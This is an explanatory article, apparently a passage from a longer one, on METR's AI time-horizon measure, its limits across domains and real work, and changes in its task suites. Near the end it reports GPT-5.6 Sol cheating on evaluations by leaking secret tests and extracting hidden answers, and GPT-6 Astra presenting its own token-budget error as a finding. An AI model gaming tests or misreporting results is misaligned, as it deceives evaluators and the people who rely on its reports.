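Faulty tasks also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If the scoring program rejected correct answers on two tasks out of every 100, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero. The same faults would hardly affect a 50% horizon, because an agent that deserved 50% would score 49%. Kwa says the share of faulty tasks would need to be far below 1%, which is a demanding standard because METR sometimes has to fix tasks in the middle of an evaluation.

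### Does the headline depend on choosing 50%?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects that METR's headline result depends on accepting 50% as the success rate. He is right that the length of the horizon depends on this choice. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The two figures are equally accurate, but a newspaper that printed "25 minutes" would have left readers with a very different impression.

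*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons but grew in a similar way. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though it has not measured them.

If the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate, the 80% horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap between them is about 2.3 doublings, so the delay would be about 16 months if horizons double every seven months, or about nine months if they double every four.

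METR's answer has a weakness. The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the steepness of its fitted curve, so parallel trends show that the steepness has stayed about the same from model to model, but not that success on short tasks, looked at separately, has improved at the same pace. The steepness also changes sometimes. From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5, released less than three months apart, the 50% horizon grew by about 70%, from roughly 80 minutes to 137, while the 80% horizon grew by only 25%, from 20 minutes to 25. Two models are too few to establish a lasting change, but they show that the gap between the two horizons can widen.

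People who compare a horizon with a forecast therefore need to use the same success rate for both. After GPT-5's release, a commenter on tdko's post compared its 80% horizon of 25 minutes with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario that forecast very rapid AI progress. The scenario's fastest curve, also drawn for 80% success, reached four hours at the end of 2025. That was almost ten times as long, and the commenter took it as strong evidence against the scenario. If the commenter had mistakenly used GPT-5's 50% horizon, the gap would have been less than twofold, and the forecast would have seemed nearly on track.

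## Which kinds of work the figure covers

A success rate applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon is little evidence about a two-hour job in accounting or nursing.

People who repeat the figure often leave out which field it covers. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, posts sharing METR's chart on X tend to imply, or state outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Faisal's headline about "a Week's Worth of Human Work" doesn't mention a field either. It adds that AI fails at judgment, but readers could still think it covers any office task with a checkable answer. "AI can now finish some software tasks that take people a week" would have been accurate.

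Kwa and colleagues chose the original tasks to capture the skills needed for research and software engineering. The trading simulator and data conversion tasks do not involve talking to anyone, and a program can score both.

Even within software, coverage is thin at some task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that take people between one and four hours, the range in which leading models' horizons fell for much of 2025. Shorter and longer tasks also affect the fitted curve, but a model that happened to be good at those 14 tasks had a large advantage.

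### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025 METR tried its method on other kinds of work. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the researchers ran almost no new tests. They picked nine existing benchmarks for which many leading models had public scores and for which they could find or estimate human times. Those estimates came from very different places:

| Source of data | Kind of work | Where the human times came from |
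|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software projects | Estimates, collected by OpenAI, for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | Kwa's own typical times from preparing for job interviews |
| MATH | Mathematics contest questions | Kwa's own times on 28 questions, of which Kwa got 24 right |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | The average of two experts' time estimates |
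| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer by sight | The length of human demonstrations |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Driving | Distance driven, at assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

These times are much rougher than METR's usual ones, and an error in them causes a proportional error in the horizon. If Kwa solves programming problems twice as fast as a typical professional, the LiveCodeBench horizon will be half as long as it should be.

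Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to fit both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For these, METR assumed the average steepness from its own suite, about 0.87 in the formula given earlier, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. Suppose every OSWorld task took a person 112 seconds, the median, and an agent completed 42.5% of them. The formula then gives a horizon of about 80 seconds. METR's actual calculation uses the whole spread of task lengths, and it lengthens the human times by 38% because people failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

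The best models of early 2025 had horizons between 50 and 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, which means clicking through ordinary programs and websites as an office worker would. For a model with a software horizon of about 100 minutes, the horizon on visual computer use would be one to two and a half minutes.

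Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap. OSWorld found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, often after the agent had planned the right steps. METR points out that this may not explain the equally weak results on WebArena, where agents can read the underlying structure of a web page.

The pace of improvement varied less than the horizons themselves. In most of the fields METR examined, horizons doubled every two to six months. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they doubled about every three months. Tesla's driving software was the slow exception, at about 20 months. For driving, METR counted an hour without the human driver taking over as success on a one-hour task. The data came from surveys and apps used by Tesla owners, who may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well. METR thinks Waymo, which doesn't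 publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use would trail software by roughly two years, which is also METR's estimate. But the study had only one or two computer-use benchmarks, and the only others with very short horizons were in robotics, so it can't show whether weak fields generally improve as fast as strong ones. METR also warns that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. All of these tests mostly leave out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

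### When a horizon exists at all

A time horizon makes sense only if agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. Otherwise success doesn't drop to 50% at any particular task length, even though the formula will still produce a number.

METR tests for this by measuring how much an agent's odds of failing grow each time the human time for a task doubles. On METR's own suite, the odds multiply by about 1.8. If the multiplier is below 1.28 for more than half of the models on a benchmark, METR considers the link between human time and failure too weak and leaves the benchmark out of its main analysis.

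Two agents can both have a two-hour horizon but succeed at different rates on shorter and longer tasks. An agent with METR's usual steepness succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks, while one right at the cutoff succeeds on 68% and 32%. Calling the second a "two-hour agent" would hide most of what a user needs to know, since it fails about a third of the short tasks and completes about a third of the long ones.

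Time horizons are a poor measure of how well a model answers questions about videos. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours of video. This is not a 17-hour time horizon, because a person can skip to the relevant scene and may need far less time than the video lasts. The questions also stay about the same length however long the video is, and METR suspects that they need about the same number of steps.

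METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real effect of video length on the success rate. It ran the small model GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video relevant to the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect.

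SWE-Lancer is a more surprising case because it consists of software work. OpenAI built this benchmark from real freelance programming jobs, each with the price the client paid. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant correlation with price, even though price should be a reasonable proxy for hours. Kwa wrote in the January 2026 note for METR that the reason was still unclear. One possibility is that clients pay for urgency or rare skills as well as time. The result rules out a "price horizon", a fee up to which an agent can handle jobs, but not a horizon in hours for the same jobs. METR recommends reporting the share of the money an agent earns, or a plain average.

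A horizon can also disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, weak models did worse on questions that took experts longer, while the strongest did about equally well however long the questions took. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes means that success doesn't fall steadily with task length even on METR's own tasks.

### Why ten-minute tasks still need people

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks, but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, according to Kwa's note for METR. Kwa mentions the coffee figure in passing and doesn't describe the test, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement. Still, the gap makes "a two-hour model" an odd description unless the kind of task is specified.

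In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI asks about the same mismatch on a larger scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and a ten-minute AGI would do whatever a person can do in ten minutes. When Ho wrote in May 2025, the best models had horizons of around an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, but billions of people were still writing their own.

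Ho's main explanation is that the one-hour horizon applied to software. By some measures, only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software accounts for a much smaller share. Horizons can also differ enormously between fields. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that a METR-style analysis of chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Besiroglu had to guess how chess ratings translate into human time, but a chess program in 1993 could not have done a day of office work.

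The second reason is that many real tasks need a success rate of 95% or more, and horizons at that level are far shorter than at 50%.

The third reason is context, and email is the clearest example. Ho reviewed some emails received over the previous year, including one about a possible job, one following up an earlier conversation and one asking for feedback. A model could have written a fluent reply to any of them, but without access to the conversations or information about which jobs Ho would consider and how Ho likes to write to people. Giving an agent access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations for it to use would raise serious privacy and security problems.

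Ho doesn't measure how much each reason contributes, and notes that some people may simply underuse AI. The essay also predates much stronger models, so its numbers are out of date. Its argument about context is less dated, because an agent can have a longer horizon on software tasks without knowing what two colleagues agreed over lunch.

Ho also rejects the idea of splitting every long job into tiny tasks that AI can already do. Someone would then have to supply the right context for each task and work out which one caused the error when the result was wrong.

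In the comments under Ho's essay, one commenter expected benchmarks closer to real economic output to improve more slowly than METR's, while Kwa predicted that they would be harder by a constant factor but improve at a similar rate. Other fields will follow software after a fixed delay if Kwa is right, or after a growing delay if the commenter is. METR's cross-domain study two months later mostly fits Kwa's prediction, but it also relied on benchmarks, so it can't settle the question.

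### Cybersecurity, office work and physical work

Cybersecurity has the most new horizon estimates since 2025, though it is also one of the three fields METR itself covers. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five benchmarks of hacking tasks. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons were doubling roughly every five months. The firm Lyptus Research later worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The longest horizons in that study were 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*.

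Going from six minutes to 3.2 hours takes five doublings, or about two years at either study's pace. Less than a year separates the two sets of models, so much of the jump must come from differences in method. Peters later agreed that the human times behind the estimates may have been a large part of why the first figure was so low.

Cyber horizons also depend on test conditions. Lyptus limited each model to two million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) applies a similar cap of 2.5 million. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that without the cap, models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon, and that results under the cap understate what the models can do. Opus 4.6's software horizon was about 12 hours, nearly four times its cyber horizon, but the token cap may account for some of that difference.

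Models have been tested on office work, but there is no comparable time horizon for it. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. To turn such a test into a horizon, Epoch would need human completion times for tasks of many different lengths, and the models would have to do worse on the longer ones. For physical work, METR's published figures cover little beyond Tesla's software, a robotics benchmark and the coffee example.

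### A short horizon elsewhere does not refute the software figure

The opposite mistake is to conclude that METR's number is wrong because AI does badly in some other field. A two-minute horizon for making coffee and a two-hour horizon for software can both be right, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Naam comes close to this mistake by calling METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, "wrong" because agents inside OpenAI and Google have much shorter horizons on real research work. That evidence is a serious problem for anyone who extends METR's curve to research as a whole, and forecasters are Naam's main target. But Naam also acknowledges that METR's figure measures performance on benchmarks. OpenAI's and Google's staff gave their agents different and messier tasks, so their short horizons don't show that METR measured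 its own tasks badly. To challenge the software figure itself, a critic would need to show that agents do much worse than METR's curve predicts on new, self-contained software tasks with measured human times.

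## Why success on test tasks differs from success on the job

Because eight hours is a working day, readers easily conclude that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could take over a programmer's day. METR's own wording has sometimes encouraged this. In their abstract, Kwa and colleagues predict that AI systems will be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks". METR omits this condition in the summary on its website, which Transformer quotes, and predicts that agents will independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks.

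Suppose a programmer at an online shop hears that refunds take too long. The programmer spends the day finding out whether the software or the approval process is causing the delay, asking a colleague why the code contains an odd check, rewriting part of the code and persuading a reviewer to accept the change. A test task made from the same problem would provide the refund program, 1,000 sample records and an instruction to process them in under ten seconds, and a script would time the program.

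A test task and a task on the job could each take a skilled person eight hours, but an eight-hour time horizon covers only the test task, because that task is self-contained and a program can score it.

### Knowing the project

METR's tasks are low-context, so people can do them without having worked on the project before, but the baseliners still needed time to get oriented. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts, according to an appendix that Transformer quotes. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, many baseliners spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know.

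People who already know a project can finish its tasks much faster than outsiders. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of issues from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, the programmers who look after a project and decide which changes go into it. AI agents did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon is therefore a reasonable guide if the hours are what an outsider would need, but a poor one if they are what the person who normally does the work would need.

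If the same ratio held for longer work, a maintainer would need between 27 and 96 minutes for a task at the eight-hour horizon. A company whose staff know their code well could then expect an "eight-hour" agent to have a 50% chance of completing a job that takes one of them that long. The ratio comes from a handful of issues at one organisation, and it probably exaggerates the difference on long tasks, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once however much work follows.

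An agent can make up for some of its inexperience by reading a whole codebase quickly, but it cannot find out this way what nobody wrote down. For example, a refund program may contain an odd-looking check that was added because of a fraud two years ago, which only one colleague remembers. An agent asked to make the program faster may well delete the check and still pass the speed test.

### Vague goals

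In a workplace, it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in its discussion of METR's tests. The shop's programmer has to decide what "too long" means before writing any code, while in a METR task that kind of decision has already been made.

Agents do much better when someone has clearly defined the goal. Cotra describes agents that built a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a very large game to another system, work that would take people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a simple reading of the agents' time horizons would have suggested. The goal is unusually clear for a C compiler, which turns programs written in C into instructions a computer can run. Published standards describe in great detail how C works, and the agent can check its progress by compiling a program and running it.

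In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment, where the agent gets no quick signal of whether it is on the right track. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

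Training explains some of this difference. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the successful ones. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where the answer may take months to emerge and people may still disagree about it.

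Models' results on evaluation design are nevertheless improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. This rating seems at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but Faisal explains that a promising design may still be unusable. Because METR has only a few judgment tasks and most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on these tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models were weak at open-ended work, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more research.

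These tasks also require difficult judgment. Inventing an evaluation that METR's own staff would want to use is closer to a senior researcher's job than to deciding how fast a refund should be. An agent could fail to invent such an evaluation and still make adequate decisions about refunds, which METR's results do not cover.

### Messy tasks

METR recognised from the start that its tasks were tidier than real work, and Kwa and colleagues listed several differences. No task involves other agents to coordinate or compete with. Few tasks penalise a single mistake or require the solver to economise on a limited resource, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. The shop's refund system, by contrast, keeps handling customers' money while the programmer works on it, and one wrong command could pay everybody twice.

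The researchers drew up 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task is novel, limits resources or takes place in a changing environment, and scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on them. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But models improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off.

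The researchers also read a sample of failed runs, 31 by a GPT-4 model and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. The main problem was repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of GPT-4's runs and two of o1's, and giving up too early in eight of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's. The comparison is uneven because o1 solved more of the easy tasks and so failed on harder ones. The researchers' general impression was that agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

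The similar trends give some support for using horizons to follow progress, but this evidence is limited because even the messier half consists of tasks that a program can score. Those tasks are messy only compared with other test tasks. The researchers accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the work that would have to be automated to replace software engineers.

### Passing the tests and passing review

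A scoring program checks whether code does what the task asked. A colleague who has to work with the code also cares whether it is readable, has its own tests and breaks anything elsewhere. METR has measured this difference twice.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They first spent a few hours improving the agents' instructions, mainly on how to test a solution and submit it properly. For one randomly chosen run per task, they ran the tests that the original human programmers had written for the same change and judged by hand whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because it lacked tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written. Eighteen tasks with one run each are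 too few for a reliable percentage.

The second study was much larger, and its reviewers were maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, as The Decoder reports. All three projects supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that companies often cite when they release a model. METR (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

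Maintainers are not perfectly consistent and sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them judge changes written by people and adjusted the agents' results accordingly. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to the news aggregator daily.dev. They rejected changes for reasons including poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and, in some cases, failure to do the main thing the task asked for. By this measure, a model with a benchmark score of 60% would produce acceptable work on about 30% of the problems.

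If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent with a two-hour 50% time horizon would produce acceptable code for only a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would no longer have a 50% horizon, because reviewers would reject half of its work even on tasks where it always passed the tests. Real reviewers probably object less often to a one-line fix than to a day's work, so the rejection rate is likely to be lower on short tasks. The rejection rate on SWE-bench Verified also may not carry over to METR's suites, which are a different collection of tasks.

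METR does not treat the rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit. The agents submitted their code once, without feedback from the maintainers, whereas a human developer would read the comments, fix the problems and resubmit. Some rejected changes may have needed only a few minutes of cleanup. The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code. METR did find signs that models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the automatic one, but it is less certain of this result than of the others.

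In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that developers can train their models on any task that a program can score, and that they do this extensively. Agents have therefore practised on work that resembles the tests more closely than it resembles most jobs. Kwa writes that to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build scored tasks that are more realistic than those AI companies build for training, which is hard.

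### Working with other people

Collaboration is the difference with the least evidence, because METR's 2025 and January 2026 task suites left it out, although most work that lasts for months requires it. Kwa asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an agent could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job with no feedback. Kwa sees no right answer, because there are no tasks to test either reading.

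The same question arises on a smaller scale in an eight-hour task. The shop's programmer may learn partway through the morning that the finance department has changed the refund rules, and discard the work done so far. An agent with only the original instructions would finish a program that follows the old rules.

Other people can make a task harder or easier for an agent. Kwa and colleagues expect coordination and competition to add difficulty, but coworkers also answer questions and catch mistakes, and the maintainers' study shows how an agent's work suffers without that help. An agent that could ask one question at the start and respond to one round of review might do better on a real job than on a test task that takes a human the same time.

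### The case for ignoring the graph

Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that problems like these prevent anyone from drawing meaningful conclusions from METR's figures. He starts with the messier half of the tasks, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. He argues that this half is more realistic and that METR should have made it the headline result.

The 30% figure undercuts any claim that the agents of early 2025 could do an engineer's job, but it does not replace a time horizon, because an average success rate depends on how long the tasks are. The same agent would score higher on a suite with more ten-minute tasks. The figure also comes from models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

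Witkin then argues that some models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have solutions on the public internet. METR used only part of HCAST, and Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families in that selection. Eleven of those consisted of tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. An agent that remembers a published solution may pass a test and then fail on a company's private code, where it has no published solution to recall. This gives good reason to think the early horizons were somewhat too long, though nobody has shown by how much.

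The criticism that Witkin considers most serious concerns the human times. METR recruited baseliners mainly through its staff's professional contacts and usually had about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so hourly pay gave most baseliners a reason to work slowly. Given the finding that maintainers were also 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, a five-hour horizon might correspond to one hour of an expert's time.

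Some of the errors instead make tasks look shorter than they are, such as leaving out failed human attempts. The maintainers' speed is only partly an error, because "human time" depends on which humans are timed, and METR is open about using newcomers.

In the January note, Kwa responds to METR's critics in general and does not name Witkin. Kwa concedes that METR's tasks need little context and have clear goals, that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners, and that the people who design tasks may favour some kinds over others. But Kwa argues that because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, even an error that grows with task length would barely change the estimated long-run rate of improvement.

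Witkin rejects this argument, saying the errors are uneven. Experts might cut the time for long tasks far more than for short ones, which would make the growth curve much flatter. From GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, horizons grew about 3,300-fold, or nearly 12 doublings at about seven months each. By a rough calculation, if the short times are right but the long ones are five times too long, o3's horizon falls to 22 minutes and the growth to a little over nine doublings, at just under nine months each. If the long times are 18 times too long, the doubling time is about 11 months.

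Uneven errors would slow the trend, as Witkin says, but Kwa is right that progress over those six years would still be rapid even if the errors were very large. The same errors could matter much more over a year or two, because there would be fewer doublings to offset them.

One reader commented under the article that the graph clearly contains some signal, and that the useful question is how far it generalises. Someone, apparently Witkin, replied in Transformer that "the proper update is zero", meaning that the graph should not change anyone's opinion at all. METR's test on its own software is evidence against that claim. The issues in that test were outside the suite, yet the agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted. The test was small and METR ran it, but a measure with no information would have been unlikely to pass.

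### Results on real work in late 2026

A more direct approach is to give agents real jobs and judge the results as an employer would. Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people assessed their work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

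Every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, although it had many examples to follow. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. This fits the pattern in METR's results, which came from different tasks.

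None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the employee standard either, not even Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

That result partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Before publishing the October scores, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models master, only tasks that models fail will remain. A more informative comparison is an earlier attempt by Epoch's Anson Ho to automate his own job, in which AI failed every task.

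Agents can also speed up a job that they cannot do alone. In the same month that it released its new time horizons, METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, the study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its own employees assign than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

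Agents have improved fastest at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the test covers 240 projects in 23 fields. The comment says about 46% of the failures were work below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed files. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

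An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months shows that agents can do more than test tasks. But Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half of the projects, and freelance projects are among the easiest kinds of real work to hand to an agent. A client who hires a stranger has to explain the job and supply the files, and expects a finished product. That makes the work more like one of METR's tasks than like the programmer's Monday at the online shop.

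## Comparing figures from different task suites

METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and 3 hours 34 minutes in January 2026. The model was the same, but METR had replaced its TH1.0 task suite with a larger one, TH1.1, and switched to different software for running the tasks.

The two figures may not be directly comparable, even though both count human working time, because an hour of work in one suite can be harder for an agent than an hour of work in another. Suppose an agent is measured correctly on two suites whose tasks all take people two hours. It fixes half the bugs in one suite and gets 80% of the small new programs right in the other. Its 50% horizon is two hours on the bugs. On the new programs, two hours is its 80% horizon, and with a steepness of 1 its 50% horizon is eight hours.

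An agent's horizon also depends on whose times the suite uses. A project's maintainers work much faster than newcomers, so a suite that used maintainers' times would give the same agent a much shorter horizon. Even among METR's baseliners, times vary widely from person to person. ErnestScribbler calculates that if all the human times were off by that much, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

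### How METR's own figures have changed

TH1.0 had 170 tasks and TH1.1 has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Fewer than half of the tasks in the new suite, 102, are unchanged from TH1.0. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

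METR then measured 14 of its 33 models again. These are some of the 50% horizons it published in January 2026:

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | +55% |
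| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | +11% |

Horizons changed by different factors for different models between TH1.0 and TH1.1, so no single factor converts old figures into new ones. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on TH1.0 and 1.5 times GPT-5's on TH1.1. A journalist who mistakenly compared Opus 4.5's TH1.1 figure with GPT-5's TH1.0 figure would get a ratio of 2.3, and the opposite mistake would give 1.35.

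Figures for the same model also vary within a suite. According to tdko, METR reported 92 minutes for o3 in August 2025. METR's January list gives 94 minutes, and the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives about 110.

METR checked how much of the change came from the new software by running the old tasks on it. Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. The software had a proportionally larger effect on o3, lowering its horizon from 94 minutes to 78 before the new tasks raised it to about two hours. METR suspects that o3 was sensitive to the prompts and tools in the old setup. It concluded that most of the overall change was due to the tasks, and that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

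A figure can change even when the tasks and the model's runs stay the same. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on TH1.1 at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Estimates of long horizons are very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If an agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 12 hours with a curve steepness of 1 and 14.5 hours with a steepness of 0.88.

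Articles from late February and from mid-March can therefore disagree about Opus 4.6 even though both quote METR correctly. The January figures in the table also predate the correction, so METR's page is a better source for current GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 numbers.

### The newest frontier figures

By early 2026, TH1.1 was running short of tasks that were hard for the strongest models. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

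The next difficulty was cheating. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

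Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at 16-hour tasks and passes 60, ten of them by cheating. An evaluator who counts those ten as successes, or doesn't notice the cheating, gets a success rate of 60%, which at a steepness of 1 means a 50% horizon of 24 hours. Counting them as failures makes the horizon 16 hours, and discarding them makes it 20. METR adds that the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so two organisations could get different horizons from the same tasks and the same scoring rule.

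METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks can show what a model does on hard work, but they are too few to fit a horizon curve.

TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November, extends the range with its much longer tasks. The latest results for leading models therefore come from two suites:

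| Model | METR result published | Suite | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | TH1.1 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | TH1.1 | unreliable if above 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | TH1.1 | depends on the treatment of cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | TH2 | about a working week |

The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal, who doesn't give a success rate. The rate is presumably 50%, which METR usually leads with. The table also has gaps because METR does not measure every release. METR asks readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

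If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon figure is more than three times Opus 4.6's. The ratio may be roughly right, but the two figures come from different suites, and most of the human times in TH2 are estimates.

Very long tasks raise a further problem because they can often be split into shorter ones. Cotra argues that an hour spent debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a month of software work usually breaks into pieces that people can do in parallel. Many projects of several months may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. An agent that can do those tasks might then complete the whole project if it keeps good enough records, so its time horizon could rise quickly without much change in ability. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding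 the bigger picture.

A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to complete it. If a project takes one person a month and a team a week, an agent that can only just complete it would have a one-month horizon by the present method and a one-week horizon by the proposed one. Readers would need to know which method a headline used. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with each horizon as suites grow to include longer tasks, so readers can see whether tasks that take humans longer are still harder for AI.

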